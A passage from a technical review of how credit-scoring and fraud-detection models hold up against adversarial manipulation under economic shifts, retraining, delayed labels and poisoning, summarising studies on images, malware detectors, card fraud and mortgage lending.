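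If the same held in finance, a static test would still be useful for choosing between models, even though it would overstate their robustness. Improving the static score would also bring limited benefits. Extending the fitted lines to a model with perfect robustness on ordinary pictures gives a robust accuracy of only 66% to 71% on shifted small photographs and 43% on shifted large ones. On large photographs with fog, robust accuracy rose by about one point for every ten points of static robustness.

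However, the rankings are less stable than the overall fit suggests. The line fits less well for noise, fog and changes in contrast, and under those shifts it fits even worse when the weaker models are left out, leaving the better ones that a bank would normally choose from. Individual models can also fail badly. One lost 46 points of robustness under a type of noise for which the average loss was nine.

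The ranking of training methods can reverse as the same shift gets stronger. *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2023) compared more than 20 training methods on handwritten digits with ten increasing levels of noise, without an attacker. At level 4, small networks trained with the CAD method were more accurate than those trained with Mixup, 94.1% against 93.2%. At level 5 they were less accurate, 78.7% against 84.1%, and at level 6 they were behind by more than ten points. Similarly, a financial model chosen because it did best in a mild downturn might not do best in a severe one.

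Later image research has mostly built on these findings. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that models more vulnerable on one large set of photographs were usually also more vulnerable on new tasks, after researchers retrained only the last layer. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses the benchmark to test a new defence, which beat similar defences on shifted pictures.

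A model can cope well with a shift in the data and still be vulnerable to attack. Li, Wang and colleagues tested a leading model for corrupted images, which kept 83.5% accuracy on the shifted data but only 0.5% under attack. A bank that has seen a credit model perform steadily through a recession has therefore learned little about how well the model resists manipulation.

A shift in the data and an adversarial attack may interact. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) examines the reverse question, whether adversarial perturbations help or harm a model's performance under a shift. In its theory they can do either, depending on how clearly the features separate the classes and how strong the coincidental patterns are that appear in the training data but later disappear.

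### How much carries over to loans and payments

The image benchmark tests covariate shift but not concept shift, because adding fog to a picture of a dog changes the image but not its correct label. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that concept shift is common in tabular data because important variables are missing from the table. For example, a loan application does not usually record whether the applicant's employer is about to close.

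Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) are less sure that concept shift dominates. In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, they tested 19 kinds of model on 15 tabular tasks and found no clear relation between the size of the concept shift and the loss of accuracy. The loss correlated with label shift instead, at about 0.7. This is partly because accuracy weights the error rates for defaulters and non-defaulters by the size of each group, so it can change with the default rate even if neither error rate does.

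They also found that accuracy before and after a shift had a correlation of 0.81. This resembles the straight line for images, but it is weaker evidence about how models rank because it pools all 15 tasks. Some tasks are easier than others both before and after the shift, which produces a high correlation even if the order of the models within each task changes completely. One task is to predict whether borrowers will repay a loan secured on their home, and accuracy on it fell by 22.6 points between groups with different levels of estimated risk. None of the 15 shifts is a change over time, and none of the tests includes an attacker.

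Research on tabular data has mostly studied data shifts and attacks separately. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues reviewed related benchmarks and listed TableShift for data shifts and their own for attacks, but none that combined the two for tabular data. Two years later, Niewzwaag and colleagues trained on one kind of attack and tested on another, but they used stratified cross-validation, so their training and test loans came from the same distribution. For fixed tabular models, the claim that rankings measured without a shift still hold after one is therefore extrapolated from results on photographs.

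Li, Wang and colleagues found that the share of attacked images on which two models agree after a shift is also linearly related to the share before it, with a fit of 0.99 for one shift and 0.95 for another. Measuring agreement doesn't require outcomes, so lenders, who may wait years for a loan's outcome, could in principle estimate the loss of robustness at once. But without outcomes, this method cannot detect that the same applications have become riskier, which may be the main problem in a downturn.

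### What theory adds about changing regimes

Mathematical work on shifted data tries to limit how badly a model can do on data unlike its training set. *DART* (2024) derives such a limit for a model under attack. Apart from a term for sampling error, the error on the new data is at most the sum of three quantities:

- the model's loss on the old data;
- the divergence between the old data and the new;
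- the joint error of the single model that does best on both.

The second and third refer to the worst version of the new data that an attacker could produce within the budget. The third also requires outcomes from the new period, so a lender entering a recession cannot calculate it. *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation* (2025) derives a similar limit on the error for honest and attacked inputs together. Such limits help researchers design training methods, but a lender can't use them to predict when conditions will change.

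Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, treats the timing directly. The economy switches at random between calm and crisis, and the model has an error rate of R₀ in calm and R₁ in crisis. If crises make up a share π of the training data and a share q of the future, then

future error − error on the training mix = (q − π) · (R₁ − R₀)

The gap is zero if crises take up the same proportion of the future as of the past, or if the model performs equally well in crisis and non-crisis periods.

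Poudel does not consider attacks, but the identity is arithmetic, so it also holds for error rates under attack. In the worked example, suppose that 10% of past defaulters applied in stress periods and that 40% of future ones will. The share of missed defaults then rises by 0.3 × (11.5 − 2.3), or 2.8 points, without an attack and by 0.3 × (24.2 − 6.7), or 5.3 points, with one. The attack therefore nearly doubles the error in a forecast that assumes the stress-period share stays at 10%.

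To test the theory, Poudel used 25 years of daily prices for ten stock indices. He trained five kinds of model on eight years of data, had them predict whether the price would rise or fall each day over the next two years, then moved both periods forward and repeated the process. A statistical model used returns and volatility to label each day as calm or crisis. Poudel multiplied the change in the share of crisis days by a measure of how much the two regimes differ, and compared the result with the size of the actual gap in error. The correlation was 0.73 when the calculation used the true future share of crisis days, but 0.08, indistinguishable from zero, when it used only the training data.

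The first figure is less impressive than it looks, because the prediction and the gap both contain the change in the share of crisis days as a factor and would tend to move together anyway. The second figure probably makes forecasting look slightly worse than it is, because Poudel replaced the future share of crisis days with the daily probability of moving from calm to crisis. In a market where calm spells last 200 days on average and crises 50, that probability is 0.5%, while crises take up 20% of the time. But the obvious alternative, the long-run share of crisis days, would be about the same as the share in the training data and so would predict no gap.

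The difficulty arises because crises are rare and long. Poudel measures the independent information in such data by counting only blocks of days far enough apart to be nearly unrelated. For the market just described, eight years of trading, or about 2,000 days, amount to five blocks. Poudel also proves that if the training data include no crisis, some of the extra error is unavoidable however many calm days there are, because two very different kinds of crisis can follow identical calm periods. By the same reasoning, a robustness test on calm data leaves the success rate of attacks in a crisis unknown.

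Poudel recommends using the identity to examine hypothetical futures, since it cannot forecast the real one. A lender with enough defaults from a past recession could measure the share of defaults it misses under attack in each regime, then calculate the overall share if recession cases made up 10%, 30% or 50% of future cases.

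## What happens when the model ages or is retrained

The calculations so far kept the model fixed while the data changed. Banks and payment firms rarely keep a model unchanged for long, and each update can make attacks easier or harder.

### The upkeep cycle

Looking after a model in use involves four steps, which the firm repeats for as long as the model runs:

1. Monitor the data and the model's errors for signs of drift.
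2. Collect labels, which means finding out who defaulted or which payments were fraudulent.
3. Retrain the model on data that include the new cases.
4. Reset the threshold, because the new model's scores may run higher or lower than the old one's.

*Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) describes two main kinds of monitor. One compares the model's predictions with the true outcomes (labels) and raises an alarm when the error rate passes a statistical limit. The firm then retrains the model on a window of recent cases. This monitor tracks the errors the firm cares about, but it needs labels. The other compares recent inputs with older ones. It needs no labels but is more prone to false alarms. Some systems have no monitor and update the model with each new batch of data.

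Retraining changes how far a false input can move a score. In the linear model, the limit on this movement, m, grows with the size of the weights, and it was 0.35 in the earlier example. Suppose income has the largest weight and becomes a better guide to default in a downturn. Retraining might then increase the size of its weight from 2 to 3, which would raise m to 0.45. The new model would rank honest applicants better, but it would also be easier to cheat unless their scores spread out as well.

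Resetting the threshold after a downturn can reduce the share of defaulters missed under attack, but the lender may then refuse more good borrowers. In the earlier example, stress lowered defaulters' mean score by 0.8 and raised the share of them missed under attack from 6.7% to 24.2%. If the lender lowers the threshold by the same 0.8, that share returns to 6.7%. But if good borrowers' scores have not changed, the lender now refuses 42% of them, up from 16%.

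### Why labels come late

Banks commonly treat a loan as in default once a payment is 90 days overdue, so even a borrower who never pays takes about four months to be recorded as a defaulter. Most defaults happen later in the life of the loan.

Card fraud comes to light faster. In *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Nguyen, Granitzer and colleagues (2022) measured the delay in a real detection system. The operators had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, and 30% within a day. They took up to a week or ten days to block most of the others, and cardholders reported some frauds only weeks later.

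Some labels never arrive. Investigators can check only a limited number of alerts, and some customers rarely read their statements, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out. An unreported fraud stays in the data labelled as a genuine payment. Lenders also never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a measured error rate is out of date but not biased if the label delay is unrelated to both the model's decision and the outcome. If label arrival depends on either, the rate is biased. In lending, label arrival always depends on the decision. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) notes that long delays also weaken error-based monitors, because recent labels may be missing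 when needed.

One remedy is to combine two models. The card-fraud system in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) blends the scores of a model trained on delayed labels and a model trained on recent alerts that investigators have checked. The second model adapts quickly to drift. But a successful evasion attack raises no alert, so this model cannot learn from it unless investigators also check some unflagged payments.

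### Attacks on an ageing model

The most detailed measurements of how attack success changes as a model ages concern Android malware, not finance. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. It trained seven kinds of detector on apps from 2021 or 2022, then attacked them with altered malware from the same year and later years. The attacker had twenty attempts per app and saw only whether a detector flagged it. An attack counted only if all seven detectors had caught the app in its original form.

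| Years since training | Unaltered malware missed | Attack success rate | Added by the attack (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.6% | 70.0% | 45 points |
| 1 | 63.8% | 78.7% | 28 points |
| 2 | 86.6% | 89.4% | 12 points |
| 3 | 95.0% | 95.4% | 5 points |

The last column is the share of malware the detectors still caught multiplied by the attack success rate. It is approximate because the two rates come from slightly different sets of detectors and apps.

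The attack success rate rises every year, while the number of extra misses falls by almost 90%. Something similar happened in the linear example once the model had almost stopped working. After three years, the detectors catch only one malicious app in twenty, and the few they catch are probably close to the threshold.

The success rate also rose when the attack chose its alterations at random, from 46.2% to 87.6% over the same three years, so the rise does not depend on a skilled attacker. The exact rates are less certain than the trend, because they depend on how the researchers define malware. Average attack success a year after training rose from about 79% to 94% when they required four antivirus engines, instead of two, to agree on the label.

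### Five ways to maintain a detector

McFadden and colleagues then compared five upkeep policies over three years. In the table, clean performance is the F1 score on unaltered apps, multiplied by 100. All figures are averages over time (AUT).

| Policy | Clean performance | White-box attack success | Black-box attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly retraining on new apps | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
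| Adversarial training once, at the start | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly retraining on new apps | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Adversarial training, then monthly retraining on new apps and adversarial inputs | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Each monthly update added the 400 new apps for which the detector's predictions were least certain. The updates nearly doubled clean performance but barely improved performance under attack, since the new apps included no adversarial inputs.

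Adversarial training, by contrast, almost eliminated successful attacks but barely slowed the decline in clean performance. It also lowered the average F1 score in the first month from 80.4 to 74.8.

The fourth policy is the most relevant to static tests. A firm that hardened its detector and tested it at launch would have found almost no successful attacks. Routine retraining on ordinary data then raised the attack success rate back to about one in five, which a test at launch could not have revealed. Adding fresh adversarial inputs to every update prevented this and lowered clean performance by less than one point.

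The lowest figures in the table are probably too optimistic, because the attackers learned their methods in the training period and never adapted. In a separate test, white-box attackers with unlimited access to the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time with the kind of attack used in training and 16.3% with another kind.

Hardening also became much less effective when attackers gained new capabilities. When the attacker could make only the alterations that the defender had trained against, 8.7% of white-box attacks succeeded. When the researchers doubled the number of possible alterations and left the detector unchanged, 91.3% succeeded. A firm that hardens its model once is therefore protected only against the methods it knew about at the time.

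### What carries over to loans and payments

Credit models probably age more slowly than malware detectors, because most loan applicants are not trying to look different from last year's applicants. Malware authors constantly rewrite their programs to avoid detection, and McFadden and colleagues note that drift in malware detection is partly due to this evasion.

Labels are also easier to get for malware. The researchers could choose 400 uncertain cases a month and use their labels straight away. A payment firm can approximate this by sending uncertain payments to investigators. A lender can learn the outcome of an uncertain application only by granting the loan and waiting, so its hardened model would stay out of date for longer.

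The finding most likely to carry over from malware detection to finance is that retraining on ordinary data does not preserve robustness, because the cause is not specific to malware. Training fits a model to the cases it is given, so if none of them are adversarial, the model may start to rely again on fields that are easy to falsify. However, nobody seems to have published a comparable test that follows a loan or payment model through several years of attacks and retraining.

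Frequent retraining can also help the defender. Lunghi and colleagues point out that a black-box attacker finds it harder to study a model that keeps changing. Late labels add to the difficulty, because investigators may block a card next week over a payment that goes through today, so the fraudster cannot be sure the payment worked. These obstacles matter less to a gang with enough stolen cards to learn quickly.

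### Poisoning through retraining

Retraining gives fraudsters a way to influence the model without access to the bank's records. If a detector misses a fraudulent payment and nobody reports it, the bank adds the payment to the next training set as genuine. The new model may then be more likely to accept similar payments.

When a borrower overstates her income on a loan application and then defaults, the training data records a false income but the correct outcome. The lender's next model can learn from this that such applications are risky, though only after the default. Missed cases therefore poison the training data mainly in fraud detection.

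Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023), in *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, simulated attacks on regularly retrained fraud detectors, using about 470,000 real transfers from an Italian bank between October 2014 and February 2015. Real frauds were scarce, so they added synthetic ones until frauds made up about 1% of the data. They attacked six detectors for two months, with thirty victims per simulation, and averaged three simulations for each setting. The detectors retrained every week or every two weeks and gave more weight to recent transfers, with a transfer from six months earlier counting 37% as much as a new one. Once a detector flagged a fraud, the bank froze the victim's account.

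The table shows the range, across three attack strategies, of the average sum stolen from detectors retrained every two weeks. Attackers with limited knowledge did not know the detector's algorithm or its training data.

| Detector | Stolen with limited knowledge | Stolen with full knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €42,000–105,000 | €265,000–347,000 |
| Random forest with an anomaly detector | €47,000–63,000 | €213,000–328,000 |
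| XGBoost | €117,000–265,000 | €363,000–468,000 |
| Neural network | €218,000–310,000 | €461,000–555,000 |
| Logistic regression | €188,000–388,000 | €362,000–871,000 |
| Support vector machine | €187,000–350,000 | €836,000–1,029,000 |

The detectors never caught an attacker with full knowledge. They protected 53% to 91% of victims from attackers with limited knowledge, but often only after the first thefts. The amount stolen grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week.

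With limited knowledge, the attackers got only about 55 to 115 frauds into a file of some 476,000 transfers. Lunghi and colleagues had argued that the volume of payments makes poisoning impractical, but they added that retraining could make it easier by giving recent data more influence. The growth in the stolen sums seems to support their point about retraining.

The evidence that retraining helps the attacker is weak, because Paladini and colleagues did not run the attack against a detector that never retrained. Some of the growth in fraud would probably have occurred without retraining. The detectors compare each transfer with the customer's past transfers, which include any missed frauds, so each missed fraud makes the next one look more normal even to an unchanged model. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks also made little difference to the sums stolen, with one exception. Attackers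 with full knowledge took €729,000 to €914,000 from a neural network that retrained weekly, nearly double what they took when it retrained every two weeks.

The researchers also tested a defence similar to the fifth malware policy. At each retraining, the bank altered some genuine transfers to resemble the attacker's, kept those the current model missed, and added them to the training data with the label "fraud". Against attackers with limited knowledge, this cut losses with the XGBoost detector by 98% to 100%. With the random forest and anomaly detector combined, the change in money stolen ranged from a 71% decrease to a 32% increase. Attackers with full knowledge still escaped detection almost every time, but they stole 18% to 84% less. False alarms rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector.

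The defence worked mainly by stopping the first fraud against each victim. When attackers got past that stage, the sums they stole sometimes grew faster than they had without the defence. Standard adversarial training, designed for images, was little use. With the neural network trained this way, attackers who knew nothing about it stole 13% more on average, while the others stole 4% to 6% less. The training inputs did not resemble the frauds that the attackers committed.

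These results probably overstate what an outsider could steal, because the attackers practised on a model trained with earlier data from the same bank. The simulations also lasted only two months, too short to show how poisoning would combine with a change in the economy.

### Why an attack can look like honest drift

Khan and Sadaoui count both fraudsters' new tactics and honest customers' switch to mobile wallets as drift. Attacks and honest changes can produce identical monitoring data. In the linear example, the attack raised the share of missed defaulters in the calm period to 6.7%. A mild downturn that lowers every honest defaulter's score by the same 0.5 produces the same scores and the same 6.7%, so no monitor that uses only scores and outcomes can distinguish the attack from the downturn.

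When a model gets worse, the firm needs to know whether the cause is ordinary drift or an attack, because the right response differs. After ordinary drift, it should retrain on recent data. After an attack on a payment system, the recent data include missed frauds labelled "genuine", and retraining on them could make the model worse. In lending, retraining after many applicants have given false incomes would make the model give income less weight. That would limit the cheating, but it would also hurt honest applicants whose main strength is a good income.

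The inputs can help distinguish a real downturn from cheating. In a real downturn, fields that applicants cannot falsify, such as missed payments in credit bureau records, should get worse too. If only stated incomes change, cheating is more likely, although a general rise in wages could look the same. Attackers can also target the drift monitor, as Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) show for malware in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*.

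A more reliable check is to verify a random sample of applications, for instance by asking employers to confirm applicants' incomes. Because neither the model nor the applicant influences who is in the sample, the share of false statements in it is an unbiased estimate of the share among all applications. The lender also gets this estimate within days, without waiting for defaults.

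## How the attacker's means and motives change

Most of the tests described so far gave the attacker the same budget and motive in every period. In practice, both depend on prices, rewards and what the attacker has learned. Even if a tester keeps ε constant, the attacker being tested may be stronger in one year than in another.

### The same ε in two periods

Testers often standardize each field before they attack it:

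z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the raw value, and μ and σ are the field's mean and standard deviation in the training data. A budget of ε on z lets the attacker change x by up to εσ. Suppose one field is the percentage change in an applicant's income over the past year, and its standard deviation is 1 percentage point in the training data and 3 points in a later, more turbulent period. With an ε of 0.1, the attacker can change the field by up to 0.1 points. If the lender retrains on the later data and recalculates σ, the same ε allows up to 0.3 points, even though applicants' ability to misreport their income has not changed.

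If the model's score changes by 2 for each percentage point, the attack moves the score by 0.2 on the old scale and by 0.6 on the new one. A lender that ran the same test before and after retraining would find the attack three times as strong the second time, even if the new model scored every raw application exactly as the old one did.

The right scale depends on what limits the attacker. If the lender looks for unusual values, an applicant can hide a bigger lie when honest values vary more, so the budget should grow with σ. If the limit is money or paperwork, the spread of other people's incomes doesn't affect the budget. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by stating the budget in raw units and running the test on both scales.

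The same ε can also mean very different things for different fields. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attacked a logistic regression trained on the public two-day file of card payments, with an ε of 2.2 in each field's own units. In one altered fraud, the time moved by 2.2 seconds, the amount fell from 19.73 to 17.53, and one of the 28 anonymous fields went from −0.15 to −2.35. The one-step attack moves every field by the same number, so the anonymous field's change is relatively larger because of the units. The researchers conclude instead that the attack targets the abstract fields rather than the raw details of the payment.

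In their test, the share of frauds caught fell from 92% to 56% as the attack budget ε rose to 2.2, and then stopped falling. In a linear model, a larger budget should lower every fraud's score further, so the plateau is probably caused by rounding. When the model's estimated probability of fraud is so high that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient rounds to zero and the attack leaves the payment unchanged. If so, the model is more vulnerable than the 56% suggests.

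### Budgets in money

To limit attackers by cost instead of distance, Kireev and colleagues give each change to a field a price in dollars and add up the prices of all the changes. They test two kinds of attacker. One will spend up to a fixed sum on any attack. The other looks at the profit and attacks only if

g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ

- g(x) is the gain from getting the application or payment accepted.
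- c(x, x′) is the cost of turning the honest record x into the false one x′.
- τ (tau) is the smallest profit that makes the attack worthwhile.

In an experiment on the IEEE-CIS online payments data, the attacker could change three fields. The estimated costs were $0.10 to disguise the device, $0.20 for a new email domain and about $20 for a different type of card, based on dark-web prices at the time. Averaged over three kinds of model, the attack succeeded 45% of the time with a budget of $10 and 57% with a budget of $30. Since $10 is not enough to buy a card, the successful attacks at that budget cost at most $0.30 each.

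An attacker with a fixed budget in money can also become stronger or weaker as prices change. If the price of a stolen card fell from $20 to $5, a fraudster with $10 could make all three changes and would succeed 57% of the time. Traders are similarly limited by the cost of moving market prices, which also varies.

The researchers also put a price on changing 26 of the fields in a set of about 300,000 home-loan applications. Changing the hour of the application costs $0.10, a new phone number $10, a temporary transfer of a car's ownership $100 and a fake diploma $1,000. They assume that overstating income by $1 costs $1. This probably overstates the cost of large lies, because a forged payslip costs about the same whatever figure is on it.

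Their most elaborate cost model is for a credit score, which a borrower can raise by paying someone with excellent credit to share an account. They assume that each such deal moves the score, on a scale from 0 to 1, halfway to the maximum. Going from x to x′ then takes log₂[(1 − x)/(1 − x′)] deals, at an illustrative $10,000 each. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, although a standard limit ε on the size of a change would treat the first as five times as large.

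A profit-seeking attacker will spend at most g(x) − τ, so the budget grows with the size of the loan. When house prices rise and a buyer needs $250,000 instead of $200,000, a fraudster who never intends to repay has $50,000 more to gain. Kireev and colleagues count the whole loan as gain, which gives average profits of $400,000 to $600,000 per successful attack. Counting it this way makes sense for someone who plans to disappear with the money, but it greatly overstates what an ordinary borrower gains from a lie.

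The choice of budget also affects defence. Adversarial training against a fixed sum did little to stop profit-seeking attackers on the home loans, and at one setting it increased their average profit. Training with a budget based on each loan's value helped against both kinds of attacker. A lender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, since a model that resists attackers with low costs also resists those with higher costs. But that bound can become too high when prices fall, and models trained against a budget of $10 did badly against attackers who spent $1,000.

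### When the incentive changes

Whether anyone tries to deceive a model depends on who bears the loss. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, studied US subprime mortgages issued between 1997 and 2006, when lenders sold a growing share of their loans to investors. The investors saw reported facts such as the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the value of the house, but not what a loan officer might learn from talking to the applicant, such as that the applicant was about to lose their job. A lender that keeps a loan has reason to use both kinds of information, but a lender that plans to sell it earns nothing from information the investors cannot see.

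As lenders sold more loans to investors, they began to set interest rates using only the reported facts. A default model fitted to loans from years with few sales then predicted too few defaults in years with many. These errors were systematic and concentrated among borrowers for whom the unreported information mattered most.

This was concept shift caused by a change in motive. Borrowers with the same reported facts had become riskier because lenders no longer screened out the bad cases. The reported facts could all be true, so this was not an evasion attack in the usual sense, and a test that alters the inputs would not have found the problem.

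Falling house prices also raised defaults after 2006 and would have made most models fitted to earlier loans too optimistic. The borrowers for whom unreported information mattered most may also have been the most exposed to the fall. The evidence from interest rates is harder to explain by falling prices, because lenders set those rates before prices fell.

Outright falsehoods on mortgage applications seem to have increased in the same boom. In *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications during the Credit Expansion of 2002 to 2005*, Mian and Sufi (2017) compared income growth on home-purchase mortgage applications with income growth in tax records for each US ZIP code. Incomes on applications outgrew those in tax records most in ZIP codes with low incomes and low credit scores, where mortgage lending was also growing fastest. From 1991 to 2007, the two growth rates were generally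 positively correlated across ZIP codes, except between 2002 and 2005, when the correlation turned negative. Some of the gap may not be due to fraud, since home buyers in a poor area can earn more than existing residents.

In both studies, the motive to mislead is strongest in a boom. This affects any comparison of calm and stressed periods, because total damage depends on how many people attack as well as how often they succeed. In the earlier worked example, if every defaulter cheated, the attack added 4.4 percentage points to the share of missed defaulters in calm periods and 12.7 points in stressed ones. If half of them cheat in a boom but only a tenth do in a downturn, when lenders check documents more carefully, the attack adds 2.2 points in the boom and 1.3 in the downturn. Cheating could instead be more common in a downturn, since people who have lost their jobs have more reason to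 lie. A robustness test that attacks every record cannot show which is the case.

### What it costs to game a score

To separate manipulation from everything else that changes, researchers can vary the reward for cheating at random and leave the economy alone. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, did this with 1,557 people in Kenya, where many lenders base credit scores on how applicants use their phones. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making real loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid cash rewards. The experiment had three stages:

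1. For some weeks the participants earned nothing for changing their behaviour, and the app recorded their normal phone use.
2. In other weeks the app paid randomly chosen participants for one behaviour, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. Their responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change.
3. Finally, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified them as, say, high earners. Some saw the exact scoring rule and others did not.

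In the researchers' model, changing a behaviour by *a* actions per week costs a person ½α*a*² in effort and money, so each further action is harder than the last. If the rule pays β per action, the person gains most by changing the behaviour by β/α actions per week. The table gives the estimated α for four behaviours, with their weights β in two rules for predicting income. The standard rule comes from LASSO, a form of regression that keeps only a few fields. The robust rule accounts for how people will respond to it.

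| Behaviour | Cost α (cents per action squared) | Standard rule (cents per action) | Robust rule (cents per action) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | 0.591 | 0.625 | 0.542 |
| Outgoing texts | 0.035 | −0.395 | −0.107 |
| Incoming texts | 0.038 | 0.065 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0.058 | 0 | −0.121 |

High earners sent fewer texts, so both rules penalize texting, but texting is easy to change. A typical participant should send about 11 fewer texts a week under the standard rule (0.395/0.035) and about three fewer under the robust rule. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls, which are about 17 times as hard to change.

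The researchers measured each rule's error as the typical dollar gap between what it paid and what it would have paid had it known the participant's true characteristics. Across three targets (income, intelligence test score and overall phone activity), the standard rule's error was $4.00 when the rule was secret and $4.93 when participants could see it, an increase of 23%. The robust rule's error when disclosed was $4.31, only 8% above that of the secret standard rule. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of the study, reported corresponding increases of 23% for the standard rule and 9.3% for the robust one, with standard errors of about 6 and 4 percentage points.

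Who saw the rule was random, so a change in the economy cannot explain the extra error. The Rajan, Seru and Vig study has no randomized comparison. However, the Kenyan experiment is further from lending in other ways. It had no rule for predicting default, and a dozen measures of phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, so the income rule had little accuracy to lose. Participants who saw the income rule sent about 16 fewer texts a week on average, but the margin of error was wide enough to include no change. Participants also changed their actual behaviour, whereas a loan applicant can report a false number.

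A lender could not easily run such an experiment on its own customers, but it might get useful cost estimates by asking people to predict the results. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including researchers and online workers, to predict how far Kenyans would change each behaviour for a given reward. The predictions implied costs that were too low, but these had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured costs.

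The same researchers showed in a simulation why retraining alone may not solve the problem. One field in the simulation is highly predictive but easy to change. The standard rule has a mean squared error of 0.27 while people behave normally and about 3,960 once they respond to the rule. Retraining on all the data collected so far reduces the error to 626 after one round, 4.4 after three and 1.96 after a thousand. The robust rule has an error of 1.94 from the start.

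A model retrained only on the latest round never settles. When people fake the field, it stops being informative, so the next rule gives it little weight. People then stop faking it, it becomes informative again, and the following rule gives it a large weight. The researchers chose the numbers to make standard methods fail, so the size of the errors means little. But a lender that retrains only on recent data could see a similar cycle.

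### What fraudsters know, and for how long

The Kenyan participants either saw the scoring rule or had to guess it. Card fraudsters are in between, because they can learn from refused transactions but use up cards doing so. In 2023, Lunghi and colleagues asked how many cards an attacker would need to be a realistic threat.

*FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who has no training data and cannot see inside the detector. He sets some payment fields, such as the amount, and knows others, such as the card's brand, but he may not see the past use of the card or of the merchant's terminal. He uses reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded actions more likely to be repeated. For each payment, a small neural network takes the known fields and outputs a range of values for those he can set. The attack picks values from that range, submits the payment,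 and adjusts the network according to whether the payment goes through. Every query is a real attempt at fraud, so the attacker has no practice runs.

The detectors combined a machine-learning model with a rule that rejects extreme values. For comparison, the researchers tested mimicry, in which the fraudster has a sample of genuine customers' past payments and copies their typical values. The table shows the share of fraudulent payments that the detectors accepted in simulated card data.

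| Detector | Hidden from the fraudster | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 | Best mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | Nothing | 15% | 37% | 75% | 86% |
| Random forest | Card and terminal history | 24% | 25% | 28% | 26% |
| Neural network | Nothing | 72% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Neural network | Card and terminal history | 80% | 93% | 97% | 33% |

These are running averages, so the attacker in the first row, who averaged 75% overall, must have succeeded in about 88% of attempts 1,001 to 4,000.

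Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues note that a pattern of fraud may stop working once the bank updates its model, but they tested only detectors that never changed. Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much updates could help. If the bank updated the random forest after every 300 attempts, and each update made everything the fraudster had learned useless, his success rate would fall from 75% to 15%. Against the neural network, the same updates would lower it only from 89% to 72%, because he learns so quickly. Updates would make little difference to the random forest with hidden histories, because he learns almost nothing against it.

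The fraudster also loses a card with each refused payment. In the first row, he loses about 630 cards in his first 1,000 attempts, worth about $12,600 at the $20 per card that Kireev and colleagues assumed. Against the neural network, he loses 140 cards, worth $2,800. Frequent updates therefore protect a bank best when its model is hard to learn.

The experiment differs from real payments in ways that favour the attacker. In the experiment, the attacker learns at once whether a payment has worked, and a real gang would have to make thousands of attempts before the bank reacted. The researchers also trained the detectors on equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments, although fraud is very rare in real data.

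Assuming that an update makes an attacker's old knowledge useless is also too favourable to the bank. Fok and colleagues took the 36 altered frauds that had evaded their logistic regression and tested them on a random forest, a very different kind of model, which accepted 34. This 94% transfer rate covers only frauds that had already evaded one model. The 34 are a little over a third of the roughly 90 frauds that the logistic regression had originally caught. If altered frauds can evade a different type of model, some should also still work after ordinary retraining.

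Attackers can also use old data. *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attack on bank fraud detectors in which a fraudster trained his own detector on old transactions, designed frauds to pass it, and evaded the real detector 60% to 100% of the time.

One proposed attacker watches hijacked customer accounts and learns which ones the fraud detector protects poorly. In tests on more than three million purchases from an e-commerce platform, choosing victims this way raised the success rate by 58% for frauds with random details and by 19% for carefully designed ones. A week of observation was enough to predict how vulnerable new customers would be. This knowledge may remain useful after a model update because it concerns customers' spending habits, but a recession that changed those habits could make it outdated.

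None of these studies attacked a model, retrained it on later data and then attacked it again using knowledge of the old version. The two models in *Foe for Fraud* were trained on the same two days of payments, which makes attacks transfer more easily than they would between an old model and its replacement. A bank could measure how fast attackers' knowledge becomes outdated by keeping the frauds that got past its old model and scoring them with the new one.

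## The direct test on consumer loans

Only one published study has attacked credit models separately in calm and stressed periods. In *Conditional Adversarial Fragility*, Baviskar argues that the same attack does more damage when the economy is under stress, even if the models perform equally well in both periods without an attack. The study's main result is a near doubling of the damage. Its tables let readers check much of the reasoning behind that figure, and most of the checks weaken it.

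### How the study compared calm with stress

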